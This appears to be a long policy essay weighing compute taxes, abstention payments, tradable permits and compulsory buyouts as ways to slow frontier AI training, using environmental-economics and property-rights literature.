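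One option from AI Futures Project would require each company to spend, for example, 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. A government could instead pay companies to divide their compute this way. If a company used all its compute to serve customers, it would stop frontier training but keep earning, so the payment would only have to cover the income it lost by switching. The contract would need to prohibit storing up training data for later. AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by outside AI systems.

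Harstad thinks leasing may be enough for coal too, and safer than buying where a country might seize a mine it has sold. Mongabay's *Want to stop climate change buy fossil fuel deposits* (2012) suggests annual rent instead of a lump sum for the Yasuní initiative, Ecuador's plan to leave oil under a national park. Rent suits a poorly understood risk because the government can stop paying if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.

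A government that buys an AI company can cancel a training run without negotiating, and can read internal plans that an outside official would have to guess at. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over both companies if investors abandon them, turn them into public laboratories, and limit training according to its cost and public benefit. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute.

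Waiting for a collapse would keep the price down, but a government worried about next year's run may not have time to wait. Schneier and Sanders mention talk of trillion-dollar valuations when the two companies filed to list their shares in June 2026. Buying them at anything near that price would be a very expensive way to stop a few runs. Schneier and Sanders also accept that researchers unhappy with civil-service pay would leave, and those researchers could take what they know to a competitor. Public ownership would not guarantee restraint either, since a government that owned a leading AI laboratory might want it to stay in the lead.

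### What a six-month delay might cost

New models earn much of their money early. Dean Ball, who has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writes in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the first few months after release. Competitors then catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the profitable period. Schneier and Sanders, who are much less friendly to the industry, agree that frontier models lose their value within months.

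Neither source gives monthly earnings, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose a new model earns $500 million a month more than the model it replaces, after running costs, and keeps this advantage for six months. A developer that delays for six months while its rivals carry on may miss the whole period and lose $3 billion. If the advantage lasted only three months, the loss would be $1.5 billion.

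The figure is far lower if all the rivals delay too. The developer then earns the same $3 billion half a year later, which costs investors who expect a 10 percent annual return about $140 million. A government might get a joint delay from three developers for about $420 million, while a delay by one alone could cost seven times as much.

Idle chips could raise these costs. *Who Can Say No* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. A developer still owes that money while it isn't training. It can use most of the chips to serve customers, but perhaps not all. OpenAI has committed to roughly $50 billion of compute for 2026. If a tenth of that had no other use for six months, the delay would cost another $2.5 billion.

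The estimate also leaves out the long-term value of being first, which may be what developers care about most. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much extra risk racing companies accept to finish a month sooner. In his model, impatience and each company's disregard for harm to the others explain less than a tenth of that extra risk, and the contest for the commercial prize explains the rest. He chose the strength of the contest to match an assumed racing speed, so the share is not a measurement. Still, the result suggests that a developer asked to stop alone would want to be paid much more than the value of its lost sales.

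How these sums compare with the harm avoided depends on the disputed probabilities. To justify $3 billion, a delay would have to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.3 percentage points. In the earlier hypothetical example, the expected harm of a run was only $200 million. A payment of $3 billion would then be far more than the expected harm, even if it removed the risk completely, and a payment of $140 million would have to remove 70 percent of the risk to be justified. AI Futures Project, by contrast, uses an example in which the final stretch of AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and regulation cuts that to around 40 percent. Anyone who accepts probabilities like those would consider all these payments trivial compared with the harm avoided.

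A delay also achieves little if nobody does safety research during it. In Gan's model, a slowdown reduces risk because that research continues. Without it, going slower can increase risk, since people spend more months living with risky systems. A sensible contract would therefore require safety work during the delay, or at least pay extra for it.

### The pauses nobody paid for

Developers sometimes pause without being paid, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the first pause, after the Hugging Face break-in, covered parts of its frontier development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

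The US government has also imposed delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities. She mentions no compensation for either company. Both delays affected finished models, so they are better evidence of what a government can demand than of whether developers are willing to forgo training.

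A sceptic can say that public money would have bought nothing in these cases. Fudenberg and Koh give that view some theoretical support. In their model, when the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and profit-seeking companies can restrain themselves. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are possible, depending on what each company expects from the other. At low risk, only racing is stable.

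But the companies in that model consider only their own profits. A run could be fairly safe for its developer and still impose large expected losses on everyone else, and payment would help most in such cases. At intermediate levels of risk, a temporary payment might be enough to get companies to stop racing, after which they would have their own reasons to keep holding back.

Supporters of payment can also point out how limited OpenAI's pauses were. The first covered only parts of its frontier work and had at least partly ended by September, when the company paused training again. It also came after the break-in, when OpenAI already had a damaged reputation to repair, whereas an abstention payment is meant to produce a pause before anything goes wrong.

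According to Nolan, experts say the AI developers' employees who signed the July statement want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to every company at once, with a way to check that a slowdown is happening. Simultaneous contracts with developers could provide that, but so could a law, at much less public expense.

Payment could also weaken the message that a pause sends. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that one of the leading companies should close and announce that it does not know how to make the technology safe. The usual objection is that someone else would build the same thing, but the paper treats this as doubtful because the announcement would be so striking. If the company had just accepted $3 billion to stop, people would have an obvious reason to discount what it said.

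### Should the companies have a veto?

Some people who want a halt think any bargaining with developers is a mistake. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan that fails when an executive refuses "is no plan at all". It describes the heads of the leading companies as unreliable partners for a deal. It also argues that they have little power to halt development, because OpenAI and Microsoft might replace Sam Altman if he tried to close the company, and another developer would take OpenAI's place if it did close.

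The government would contract with the company, so replacing the chief executive would not cancel the agreement. Paying in instalments and inspecting the company would also reduce the need for trust. A harder objection is that a purely voluntary offer lets the most determined developer refuse, and that may be the one the government most wants to stop. The government could make the offer first and then pass a law covering any developer that refused, but taxpayers could fairly ask why the law shouldn't apply to everyone from the start. The best reply is that paying developers would be faster, if a few contracts could be signed while Congress was still debating the law.

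AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* opposes public funding for the industry. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the US government is already bailing out AI companies through direct investment, tax credits for data centres and help with foreign sales. It also cites a $1 billion federal loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres.

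All of that support helps companies expand, and an abstention payment would do the opposite, so the objection doesn't apply directly. But unless the contract prevented it, a developer could take a payment for skipping this year's run and spend it on chips for a larger one next year. The government would also be paying the same companies to build data centres and to leave them partly unused. Withdrawing some of the existing support first would slow expansion and save money.

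## Do a tax and a payment give the same incentive?

If a developer has its chips and staff in place and is ready to start a training run, an $8 billion tax on the run deters it as much as an $8 billion offer to drop it. Either way, training costs the developer $8 billion, in tax paid or in payment forgone. But the offer leaves developers richer than the tax does, and that affects which companies enter or stay in the industry and how much taxpayers have to pay.

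### The equivalence

Let q be the compute a developer uses for training in a year, t the tax per unit of compute, b the baseline, and s the payment for each unit below the baseline. Then:

tax = t × q

payment = s × (b − q) = (s × b) − (s × q)

Each extra unit of compute costs the developer t under the tax and s under the payment. If s equals t, the developer will choose the same amount of compute under both. The remaining term, s × b, is a lump sum, which stays the same whatever the developer does.

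At the earlier example's rate of $2 per 10^18 FLOP, a developer with a baseline of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would owe $600 million in tax for a run of that size and $200 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so it would save $400 million by shrinking the run. Under the payment, it would receive nothing for the full run and $400 million for the smaller one. The reward for shrinking is the same, but at either size the developer is better off with the payment by s × b, or $600 million.

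A tax and a payment give the same incentive only if the developer's current choices don't affect its baseline. The payment also has to cover every run size the developer is considering, because a developer that plans to stay above its baseline gets nothing for a small cut. And the developer has to be able to raise the money for the tax. If it can't borrow enough, it will have to forgo a run that would have been profitable even after tax. The incentives may also differ because people often mind losing a sum more than failing to gain it, though a company with a finance department is probably less prone to this than an individual.

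*A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton 2001) puts eight policies into one simple model and finds that all of them can cut pollution by the same amount, with different winners and losers. Suppose a price of $20 a ton leads an industry to cut its pollution from 100 tons to 60. A tax raises $1,200. A subsidy costs the government $800, and customer prices rise as much as they would under the tax, which brings the firms another $1,200. The firms' profits therefore rise by $2,000, again a lump sum, equal to $20 for each of the original 100 tons.

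In a competitive industry, new firms would normally compete away extra profits like these. Fullerton explains that the profits can last here because only firms that existed when the policy began are eligible for the subsidy. He also points out that governments usually forbid companies to agree among themselves to produce less and charge more, yet this subsidy would pay them to do it. If several AI developers accepted money to hold back new models, customers would have less choice and the remaining models could stay expensive for longer. A tax could have the same effect on customers, but the government would at least collect some revenue.

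### Four developers and an $8 billion price

Suppose each large run does $8 billion of expected harm to outsiders, leaving aside how officials would estimate that figure. Developer A expects to make $2 billion from its run, B expects $6 billion and C expects $12 billion. D has no plan to train. Assume that none of these values depends on what the other developers do.

| Developer | Value of its run | Under an $8 billion tax | Under an $8 billion offer |
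|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 billion | Doesn't train, owes nothing | Doesn't train, receives $8 billion |
| B | $6 billion | Doesn't train, owes nothing | Doesn't train, receives $8 billion |
| C | $12 billion | Trains, keeps $4 billion after tax | Trains, keeps $12 billion |
| D | No run planned | Owes nothing | Receives $8 billion |

Both policies stop A and B from training and let C train. On these figures that is the right result, because only C's run is worth more than the harm it does. Stopping A's run avoids $8 billion of harm at a cost of $2 billion in lost profit, a gain of $6 billion. Stopping B's run gains another $2 billion, so society is $8 billion better off.

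The government collects $8 billion from C under the tax. Under the offer, it pays out $24 billion and stops two runs. The whole $32 billion difference goes to the four developers, each of whom is $8 billion better off with the offer.

D receives $8 billion only because officials set its baseline too high. If they knew that D had no run planned, they would set its baseline at zero and the total bill would fall to $16 billion. But D has a strong incentive to say that it was about to train.

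Like the fixed offer described earlier, the single price overpays A and B. Officials who knew each developer's figures could stop both runs for a little over $8 billion, a third of what the uniform offer costs.

### Entry and exit

A fifth company, E, has no chips and no research team. It would have to spend $5 billion to prepare for a run, and the run would then be worth $4 billion. With no policy in place, E stays out because it would lose $1 billion. Under the tax, it has even less reason to enter.

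Under the offer, E spends the $5 billion, shows officials that it is ready to train, and collects $8 billion for not training, for a profit of $3 billion. The government now spends $32 billion and still stops only two runs that would otherwise have happened. If the offer is open again next year, E can collect another $8 billion without preparing from scratch.

The worst outcome comes if the payments end. E has already spent its $5 billion and, unless it can resell what it bought, that money is lost whether or not it trains. The run is worth $4 billion to E, so it trains. Outsiders then bear $8 billion of expected harm from a run that would not have happened without the payment programme.

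A contract could require developers to prove they have the chips and staff for a large run. This would screen out D if D has neither, but it would make the problem worse in one respect by giving E a reason to acquire them.

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether a tax and a payment give the same incentive. In 1966 Morton Kamien, Nancy Schwartz and Trenery Dolbear, and separately David Bramhall and Edwin Mills, published papers on the asymmetry between charging polluters and paying them. Plott and Mestelman replied in *A Note on the Symmetry between Bribes and Charges* (1968) with a model in which conditions change over time and information is incomplete. In that model, only the payment gives the best possible result. They claimed only that the answer depends on the details of each model, not that payments are better in general.

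In *Taxes versus subsidies*, Baumol and Oates (1988) mainly ask whether subsidies can produce the same efficient use of resources as fees. Their best-known result is that a subsidy can make each firm pollute less but still increase the industry's total pollution by attracting new firms. Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, explains how this happens in the simplest case, where pollution rises in step with output and firms can reduce it only by producing less.

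Suppose a factory makes q units a day at a cost of 100 + q² dollars, and each unit releases one kilogram of pollution. If anyone can open a factory, competition brings the price down to $20, where each factory makes 10 units a day and just breaks even. The government then offers every factory, old or new, $3.60 for each kilogram below 10. New factories open until the price falls to $19.60. At that price, a factory does best by making 8 units, and its revenue plus a $7.20 subsidy exactly covers its costs.

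Every factory now pollutes a fifth less, but customers buy more because the price has dropped. If total sales rise from 1,000 units to 1,040, the number of factories will grow from 100 to 130 and total pollution will rise 4 percent. A tax of $3.60 per kilogram would have raised the price to $23.60 and led some factories to close.

This result isn't inevitable. Kohn describes simulations by Stuart Mestelman in which total emissions fall, either because firms pollute less per unit as they shrink or because new firms bid up the pay of scarce managers. Kohn's own model adds equipment that removes pollution, which can also lower the total. The scarcity of managers has the closest parallel in AI. Few people know how to run a frontier training project, and new developers would drive up their salaries and the price of chips. Those higher costs would discourage entry, but an $8 billion payment could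 still make it worthwhile.

A government that paid any developer for each FLOP below a baseline could likewise end up with more developers, each doing somewhat smaller runs. That could be safer if the danger comes mainly from the largest model, but less safe if it comes mainly from the number of companies that have dangerous models.

*Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax* (Fullerton and Mohr, 2002) proposes combining the subsidy with a tax on output. The subsidy lowers firms' costs, which encourages them to produce more, and the tax cancels that effect. A properly designed combination is equivalent to a Pigouvian tax, and in one of the paper's computer models it brings more than three times the benefit of the subsidy alone. A government that followed this advice would have to tax developers as well as pay them, so it would lose some of the goodwill that makes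 payments attractive.

Payments can also keep companies in business when they ought to close. Suppose D is a failing developer whose chips and engineers would be more useful elsewhere. D will remain an AI company if it has to do so to collect $8 billion a year.

### What it costs to raise the money

The $24 billion that the government pays to A, B and D moves from taxpayers to the developers' owners, so it isn't itself a loss to society. But taxes on wages and investment lead people to work and invest a little less, and economists call the resulting loss the excess burden. Pezzey (2006), in *Neither the rock nor the hard place*, gives 30 cents per dollar raised as a typical benchmark.

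At that rate, raising $24 billion creates an excess burden of $7.2 billion. Stopping A and B brought a gain of $8 billion, so the offer leaves a net gain of only $0.8 billion. Once E joins, the excess burden rises to $9.6 billion and E wastes $5 billion on preparation. The programme then costs society $14.6 billion for a gain of $8 billion, even though it stops exactly the runs it should.

A compute tax instead brings in money that the government can use to cut other taxes. The $32 billion gap between the two policies therefore creates a $9.6 billion difference in excess burden at the benchmark rate. Fullerton's model leaves this out because he assumes that the government can raise whatever it needs through lump-sum taxes, which people owe regardless of how much they work or invest, although no modern government funds itself that way.

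The benchmark is uncertain, however. Pezzey and Jotzo (2010), in *Tax-Versus-Trading and Free Emission Shares as Issues for Climate Policy Design*, report that economists disagree about how large the excess burden is and even whether it is positive. At 10 cents per dollar, the excess burden of paying A, B and D would be only $2.4 billion, and the offer would be clearly worthwhile. Lowering the offer to slightly above $6 billion would also help. It would still stop A and B and would cost about $18 billion, but officials would have to guess B's figure correctly.

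### Choosing the baseline

Many of these problems come from the baseline, so the obvious remedy is to design a better one. The worst design updates the baseline automatically. Suppose officials assume that each developer would do this year what it did last year. A could then train one year, earning $2 billion and restoring its baseline, and collect $8 billion for abstaining the next. By alternating, it would collect the full price for giving up half of its runs.

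D would behave even worse. It has trained nothing, so its baseline is zero and it has no right to a payment. Suppose it could carry out a run at a loss of $1 billion. Doing so this year would qualify it for $8 billion next year, which is worth about $7.3 billion today at a 10 percent annual return. The prospect of that payment would give D a strong reason to carry out a run it had not intended to do.

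A frozen baseline prevents this. Officials take each developer's compute from a year before anyone knew about the programme and never revise it, so nothing the developer does now can raise its future payments. The principle is sound, though real programmes have had trouble protecting their baselines from manipulation, as later examples will show.

In AI, though, a frozen baseline goes out of date quickly. Suppose officials froze a developer's baseline at 10^26 FLOP and the developer now plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per 10^18 FLOP, it would receive nothing for cutting the run by four-fifths and at most $200 million for cancelling it. That averages 40 cents per 10^18 FLOP over the whole run, a fifth of the intended rate.

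Officials could instead publish a baseline that grows each year on a fixed schedule. If they assumed fivefold annual growth, a baseline of 10^26 FLOP would reach 1.25 × 10^28 after three years. If a developer started at the same level and had already planned to triple its compute each year, it would be using only 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP by then. At $2 per 10^18 FLOP below the baseline, the government would owe it $19.6 billion that year, even though the developer had not changed its plans.

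With a closed list, the government names the eligible developers at the start and never adds another, so E gains nothing by preparing. This works only if E believes the list will stay closed. A company that expects a second list next year will start buying chips now. The government will also face pressure to add companies, because the list gives a few large ones a valuable privilege.

The list also gives companies outside it no reason to forgo a run. Suppose a newcomer, F, has a run that would earn $3 billion after all its preparation costs. F would train, because it is neither paid to forgo the run nor taxed for going ahead. A closed list therefore needs a tax on the companies outside it. Once a government has that tax, it could apply the same rate to everyone and give the listed developers a fixed allowance, which is roughly what John Pezzey proposed for pollution.

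### A tax with an allowance that companies own

Pezzey (1992), in *The Symmetry between Controlling Pollution by Price and Controlling It by Quantity*, argues that economists had missed a way to make payments as efficient as taxes because of what they assumed about entry and exit. They took it for granted that firms would receive a subsidy only by being in the industry. Pezzey's alternative combines a charge with a subsidy. Each existing firm gets a threshold, pays the tax on anything above it, and receives money at the same rate for anything below it:

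amount owed = t × (q − threshold)

If the result is negative, the government pays the firm. This is the formula for an abstention payment with the signs reversed, except that developers that exceed the threshold must pay the government.

In the example, suppose the tax is $8 billion per run and A, B, C and D each have a threshold of a quarter of a run a year. C trains and owes tax on three-quarters of a run, or $6 billion. A, B and D don't train and receive $2 billion each. The government pays out the $6 billion it collects, so taxpayers contribute nothing. The tax and payments still leave each developer $8 billion worse off if it trains than if it abstains.

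The scheme works over the long run because the company owns its threshold outright. Pezzey illustrates this with a mock government bond that pays its bearer every year, forever, the current tax rate multiplied by a fixed quantity of emissions. If D held a bond like this for a quarter of a run, it could close down or sell the bond and lose nothing, so it would have no reason to stay in business just to be paid. E wouldn't get a bond and would owe the full tax on any run, so it would stay out. F would owe $8 billion on a run that earns it $3 billion, so it would stay out too.

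The bond adjusts reasonably well to changing evidence. If the government decided that large runs were safe and cut the tax to zero, the bonds would pay nothing. But if it decided that they were twice as dangerous as it had thought and doubled the tax, the bonds would pay twice as much, including to companies that had left AI years before, which voters might find hard to accept.

No government had adopted thresholds of this kind when Pezzey and Jotzo wrote in 2010. They say economists had largely ignored the idea and policymakers had ignored it completely. A more familiar version would reduce a company's tax bill but never pay it anything, which weakens the incentive not to train. With a quarter-run allowance and no payouts, B would owe $6 billion if it trained and receive nothing if it didn't. Its run is worth exactly $6 billion, so it might well go ahead.

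The reason to give companies an allowance is political. Pezzey thinks that emitters will block a tax on every unit of emissions if the rate is high enough to matter. He cites New Zealand, whose government proposed a carbon tax in May 2005 and abandoned it in November. The example is imperfect because the official reasons for abandoning it included the unfairness of large exemptions, mainly for farming. His stronger evidence is that the United States gave away about 98 percent of the permits when it limited sulphur pollution from power stations in the 1990s.

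### Tradable permits

Permits can produce the same result as Pezzey's tax. Suppose the government allows one large run a year and gives A, B, C and D a quarter of a permit each. C's run is worth the most, so C buys the other three quarters. The price of a whole permit would have to be at least $6 billion, because below that B would rather use a permit than sell, and at most $12 billion, the value of C's run. At a price of $8 billion, C pays the other three developers $2 billion each, or $6 billion in total, to go ahead with its run while they give up theirs. These are the same amounts as under the tax with an allowance.

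Like Pezzey's bonds, free permits don't reward anyone for staying in business. Fullerton notes that a company given sulphur permits could shut down and still sell them, for about $150 a ton when he was writing. If the government auctions the permits instead, it collects the money, and in his model the result is identical to a tax.

Taxes and permits differ mainly when officials are wrong about what runs are worth. If B's run were worth $9 billion, an $8 billion tax would not stop it. A limit of one permit would still allow only one run, and the permit's price would rise with demand. *Entry, exit, and instrument choice in environmental regulation* (Nikula, 2020) studies taxes and permits when only existing firms get relief from the fees, and finds that neither is always better. In Pezzey and Jotzo's climate model, the share of emissions that companies get for free may matter more than the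 choice between a tax and permits, because the government gives up revenue on those emissions.

The main recent proposal to use permits in AI is *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), which aims to cut energy use and help smaller companies. It limits only inference, the computing a finished model does to answer users. Bornstein and Bedi exclude training because they think a limit on all of a developer's FLOP would be unrealistic and would damage research, but their mathematics also applies to training.

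In their model, a company gets better performance from more FLOP but has to pay for each one. Let a be the running cost per FLOP, p the permit price per FLOP, and k a number describing how quickly performance improves with compute. The company's best choice is:

FLOP used = (k ÷ (a + p))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Without permits, p is zero. If k is 1 and the permit price is three times the running cost, each FLOP becomes four times as expensive and the company uses half as many. The number of free permits the company receives doesn't appear in the formula. It determines only how many permits the company buys or sells, so the free permits are a lump sum, like s × b.

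Bornstein and Bedi conclude that a permit system provably reduces computing. Their proof treats each company's free allowance as fixed, but they would base the allowance on the number of FLOP the company uses, multiplied by a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. A company whose chips match the benchmark would receive enough extra permits to cover every extra FLOP. Permits would then cost it nothing as it grew, and it would have no reason to compute less. A company with more efficient chips would gain spare permits by computing more. Averaging FLOP over recent years would delay this effect but not remove it.

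That rule suits Bornstein and Bedi's purpose because it rewards companies for saving electricity without limiting how many customers they serve. Using it for large training runs would be a serious mistake, much like the baseline that rose whenever D trained. Permits for training would have to come from a fixed total, with shares that don't depend on current use. Bornstein and Bedi warn about a related system in which companies earn credits for staying below a baseline. Every new company that stays below it earns credits too, so there is no limit on the total.

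The plan would also let companies save unused permits for later years. That is fairly harmless for electricity, but an AI developer could save three years of training permits and use them on one run three times as large, which may be the run the government fears most. Training permits should therefore expire, or the law should separately limit the size of any single run.

A market with so few traders might not work smoothly either. C needs a quarter of a permit from each of the other three developers, so once two have sold, the last can demand most of what C expects to earn. B might also refuse to sell at any reasonable price to keep a rival from training. Auctioning one whole permit would avoid both problems, but then A, B and D would receive nothing for not training, and the policy would cost developers about as much as a tax.

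Bornstein and Bedi also mention deposits, which a developer would pay before training and get back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. D and E could claim nothing, since neither would have paid a deposit. But a developer that felt sure of its refund would hardly be deterred, and a deposit small enough for a company to afford would cover very little of the damage from a catastrophe.

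They favour free permits partly because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. Whether free permits prevent this depends on whether a company that leaves can keep them. If it can, as under Pezzey's version of ownership, it can sell them to a rival at home and train in another country. If it loses them, it has a reason to stay, but so does a failing company like D. A rule that removed D's reason to stay would also remove a successful developer's.

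## Does a developer have a right that must be bought?

A free permit or an owned allowance gives the developer the right to do some amount of training from the start, whereas a plain tax or an auction makes the developer pay for it. Both approaches can create the same incentives, so the choice between them depends partly on whether the developer already had a right to train or everyone else had a right to live without the danger.

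### Coase and the direction of payment

In Pigou's example, the factory owner's smoke harms his neighbours, so he should pay. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that stopping the smoke would harm the owner too, because he would lose his extra shift. A government that wants the best overall result should ask which loss is bigger.

Coase's best-known example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, works through a version in which each steer does $100 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he keeps only the steers that earn him more than $100 each, which in this version is three. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $100 to have a steer removed, and the rancher will accept for any steer that earns him less. The herd is therefore three steers under both laws.

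The same reasoning applies to training runs. Developer A, from the earlier example, expects to make $2 billion from a run that does $8 billion of expected harm to outsiders. If A has the right to train, the public can offer A between $2 billion and $8 billion not to train, and both sides gain. If the public has the right, A would have to offer at least $8 billion for permission, which is more than its run is worth. A doesn't train in either case. Developer C, whose run is worth $12 billion, trains in either case but must pay for permission if the public has the right.

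However, even perfect bargaining can lead to different outcomes depending on who holds the right, because what people will pay depends on how rich they are. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, point out that a law entitling people to make noise makes noisy people richer and people who want quiet poorer, which can change how much noise they agree on.

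Who holds the right could matter a great deal when the danger is death. Suppose each of 300 million people would pay $10 to stop a run but would want $1,000 to accept it. If the developer holds the right, the public can raise at most $3 billion, and a run worth $20 billion to the developer goes ahead. If the public holds the right, the developer would have to pay $300 billion, so it abandons the run. The two amounts can differ this much because nobody can pay more than they own to avoid a risk, but people can ask for any amount to accept one, and some would refuse at any price.

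### Why the bargain fails for catastrophic risk

Coase's result also depends on the parties being able to reach and enforce a deal at almost no cost. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a polluter with 10,000 neighbours. If he needs permission from all of them, any one can hold out for a very high price. If they have to pay him to stop, each is tempted to let the others pay. Both problems would be worse for a training run that could cause a global catastrophe, because it would put about eight billion people at risk.

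A government can solve part of this problem by bargaining for all its citizens and covering the cost through taxes. But the US government represents only Americans. If it pays a developer to stop, people in other countries become safer without paying. If it sells a developer permission to train, people abroad bear the risk and get none of the money.

People who haven't been born yet can't bargain, although a permanent loss of human control over AI would affect them most. Officials can try to speak for them, but voters will judge those officials on what happens in the next few years.

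A contract also gives little protection if nobody can enforce it after a breach. If a developer secretly trains a model, a court can order the developer to return the abstention payment. But if the model has already caused the kind of catastrophe the payment was meant to prevent, there may be no court left to give that order, and no amount of money may make up for the loss.

The parties would also struggle to agree on a price, because their estimates of a run's expected harm differ by orders of magnitude. The examples above assume that everyone puts it at $8 billion. In reality, a developer might sincerely regard the public's price as absurd while the public regards it as a bargain. With so many obstacles to trading the right, whoever gets it at the start will probably keep it.

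### Four rules, and where each policy fits

The government therefore has to decide who holds the right and how it can change hands. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish two kinds of protection. Under a property rule, nobody can take the right without the holder's consent, and the holder names the price. Under a liability rule, others can take it even if the holder objects, as long as they pay a price that a court or an agency sets. With two possible holders and two kinds of protection, there are four possible rules.

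| Who holds the right | Price needs the holder's consent | Officials set the price |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Ban, unless the public's representatives permit the run | Compute tax, or damages after the harm |
| The developer | Voluntary abstention payment | Compulsory buyout: the government stops the run and compensates the developer |

A compute tax fits its category imperfectly because the developer pays before any harm occurs, and the money goes to the government rather than to the people at risk, who may never receive any of it.

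Calabresi and Melamed thought legal scholars had overlooked the compulsory buyout, partly because courts are badly placed to decide how much each beneficiary should contribute. Legislatures can spread the cost through taxes. The main weakness of a voluntary offer is that the most determined developer can refuse it, and a compulsory buyout would remove that option.

A court ordered something very close to a compulsory buyout weeks before their article came out. Spur Industries ran a cattle feedlot in a farming district near Phoenix, and Del Webb, a property developer, built the town of Sun City nearby. The flies and smell hurt Webb's sales. The feedlot was a lawful business that had become a nuisance only because homes had arrived. The Supreme Court of Arizona (1972) closed it but made Webb pay the reasonable cost of moving or shutting it down. According to ELR's *Spur Indus., Inc. v. Del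 E. Webb Dev. Co* (1972), a summary of the ruling, a business can recover these costs when a property developer has knowingly brought people into an agricultural or industrial area.

That reasoning does little to help AI developers, because the public did not move next door to them. A closer parallel would be a state that invited a company to build a data centre for frontier training and then outlawed the training.

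Calabresi and Melamed also use a buyout to deal with unequal wealth. In their example, a factory that burns cheap coal pollutes a rich neighbourhood, employs poor workers and sells mostly to poor customers. If the homeowners can force the factory to burn cleaner coal but must pay the cost of the switch, the air improves and the workers keep their jobs. The owners of AI developers are mostly richer than the taxpayers who would compensate them, so the same concern for the poor favours a tax.

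Compensation for a buyout is easier to calculate than a Pigouvian tax. Officials must estimate the harm to set the tax, but they can base compensation on the developer's loss, which they can estimate from its costs, contracts and past sales. That is also hard, but the plausible estimates probably differ by billions of dollars rather than by a factor of a thousand. Officials would still need some idea of the harm to decide whether stopping the run was worth the price.

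Lawmakers could also forbid the sale of the public's right, as they do with the right not to be enslaved. Calabresi and Melamed suggest this approach for pollution that the present generation could tolerate but later ones could not reverse. For AI, this would mean banning the most dangerous runs, however much a developer offered to pay.

### Is it fair to charge for not training?

Even if developers have a right to train, it might be wrong for them to demand money for not using it. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick 1974), which defends strong property rights and a very small state, offers a way to tell a fair sale of restraint from something closer to extortion.

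Someone who buys bread is better off than if the baker had never existed, but someone who pays a gangster not to smash his windows is no better off than if the gangster had never existed. Nozick saw that this comparison alone doesn't show whether an exchange is fair. Suppose your neighbour plans to put up an ugly building on his own land, as he has every right to do. You would be better off if he had never existed, yet if he really wants the building, paying him to give it up is a fair exchange, which Nozick calls productive. If he never wanted the building and announced it only so that you would pay him to stop, the exchange is unproductive, because there would have been no threat if you couldn't pay to remove it.

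If everyone knew that such payments were impossible, the neighbour who wants the building would still put it up, and you would be worse off. You would lose nothing to the neighbour who wanted only your money, because they would have no reason to mention a building.

By this test, paying A to abstain is legitimate, because A would train if nobody could pay it not to. D had no plan to train, so any payment to D is unproductive. An announced run is therefore weak evidence by itself that a developer would train without the prospect of payment. Officials would want to know whether the developer had booked chips, hired staff and promised the model to customers before it had any hope of being paid to abstain.

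Developer E, which prepared for a run only to claim a payment, is harder to judge. Once it has spent its $5 billion, it would train if payments became impossible, so paying it to abstain now seems worthwhile. But E created the danger in order to be paid to remove it. Nozick's example suggests looking at why E began its plan, and on that basis it deserves no payment, although it would then go ahead with the run.

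Nozick also limits the price in a related case, in which an author has found an embarrassing fact about someone. The author may charge for leaving it out of a book, but only as much as the book would lose in royalties. If the same limit applied to training, A could charge at most $2 billion for giving up its run, while the uniform offer described earlier would pay it $8 billion. A compulsory buyout that covered only a developer's losses would come close to this limit.

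The test is hard to apply because motives are hard to see and often mixed. A developer that really intends a run of 10^26 FLOP might announce one three times as large because it expects an offer of payment. Officials can't easily tell how much of the announced run is genuine. How often payments tempt people into such plans is a historical question.

A payment can also pass the test and still do little for the public, if a rival trains a similar model anyway.

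Some people would reject the test altogether. If the neighbour may build for any reason, including spite, it is unclear why wanting money should make his offer improper. This is a serious objection to punishing developers who sell their restraint, but a weaker objection to a government refusing to buy it, since the government doesn't have to accept every lawful offer.

The most serious problem with the test is that it assumes the developer has the right. The neighbour has a right to build on his land, and his building would only be ugly. A developer whose training run might kill people is claiming a broader right. Nozick thought that people forbidden to do something risky sometimes deserve compensation, such as an epileptic who may not drive. But he considered limiting this to activities that almost everyone takes part in, which would exclude an unusually dangerous manufacturing process.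 Frontier training, which only a handful of companies do, looks much more like that process than like driving.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* adds that Nozick writes about acts that "might harm" others rather than acts that might violate their rights. On most views, a new AI model that takes a translator's customers harms her without violating her rights, while a model that helps someone start an epidemic does violate the victims' rights. A developer therefore has a better case for payment when the government wants to slow job losses than when it wants to prevent mass death.

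### The view that developers owe the public

Some critics of AI development start from libertarian ideas much like Nozick's and conclude that developers should pay instead of being paid. Their proposal is called "apocalypse insurance".

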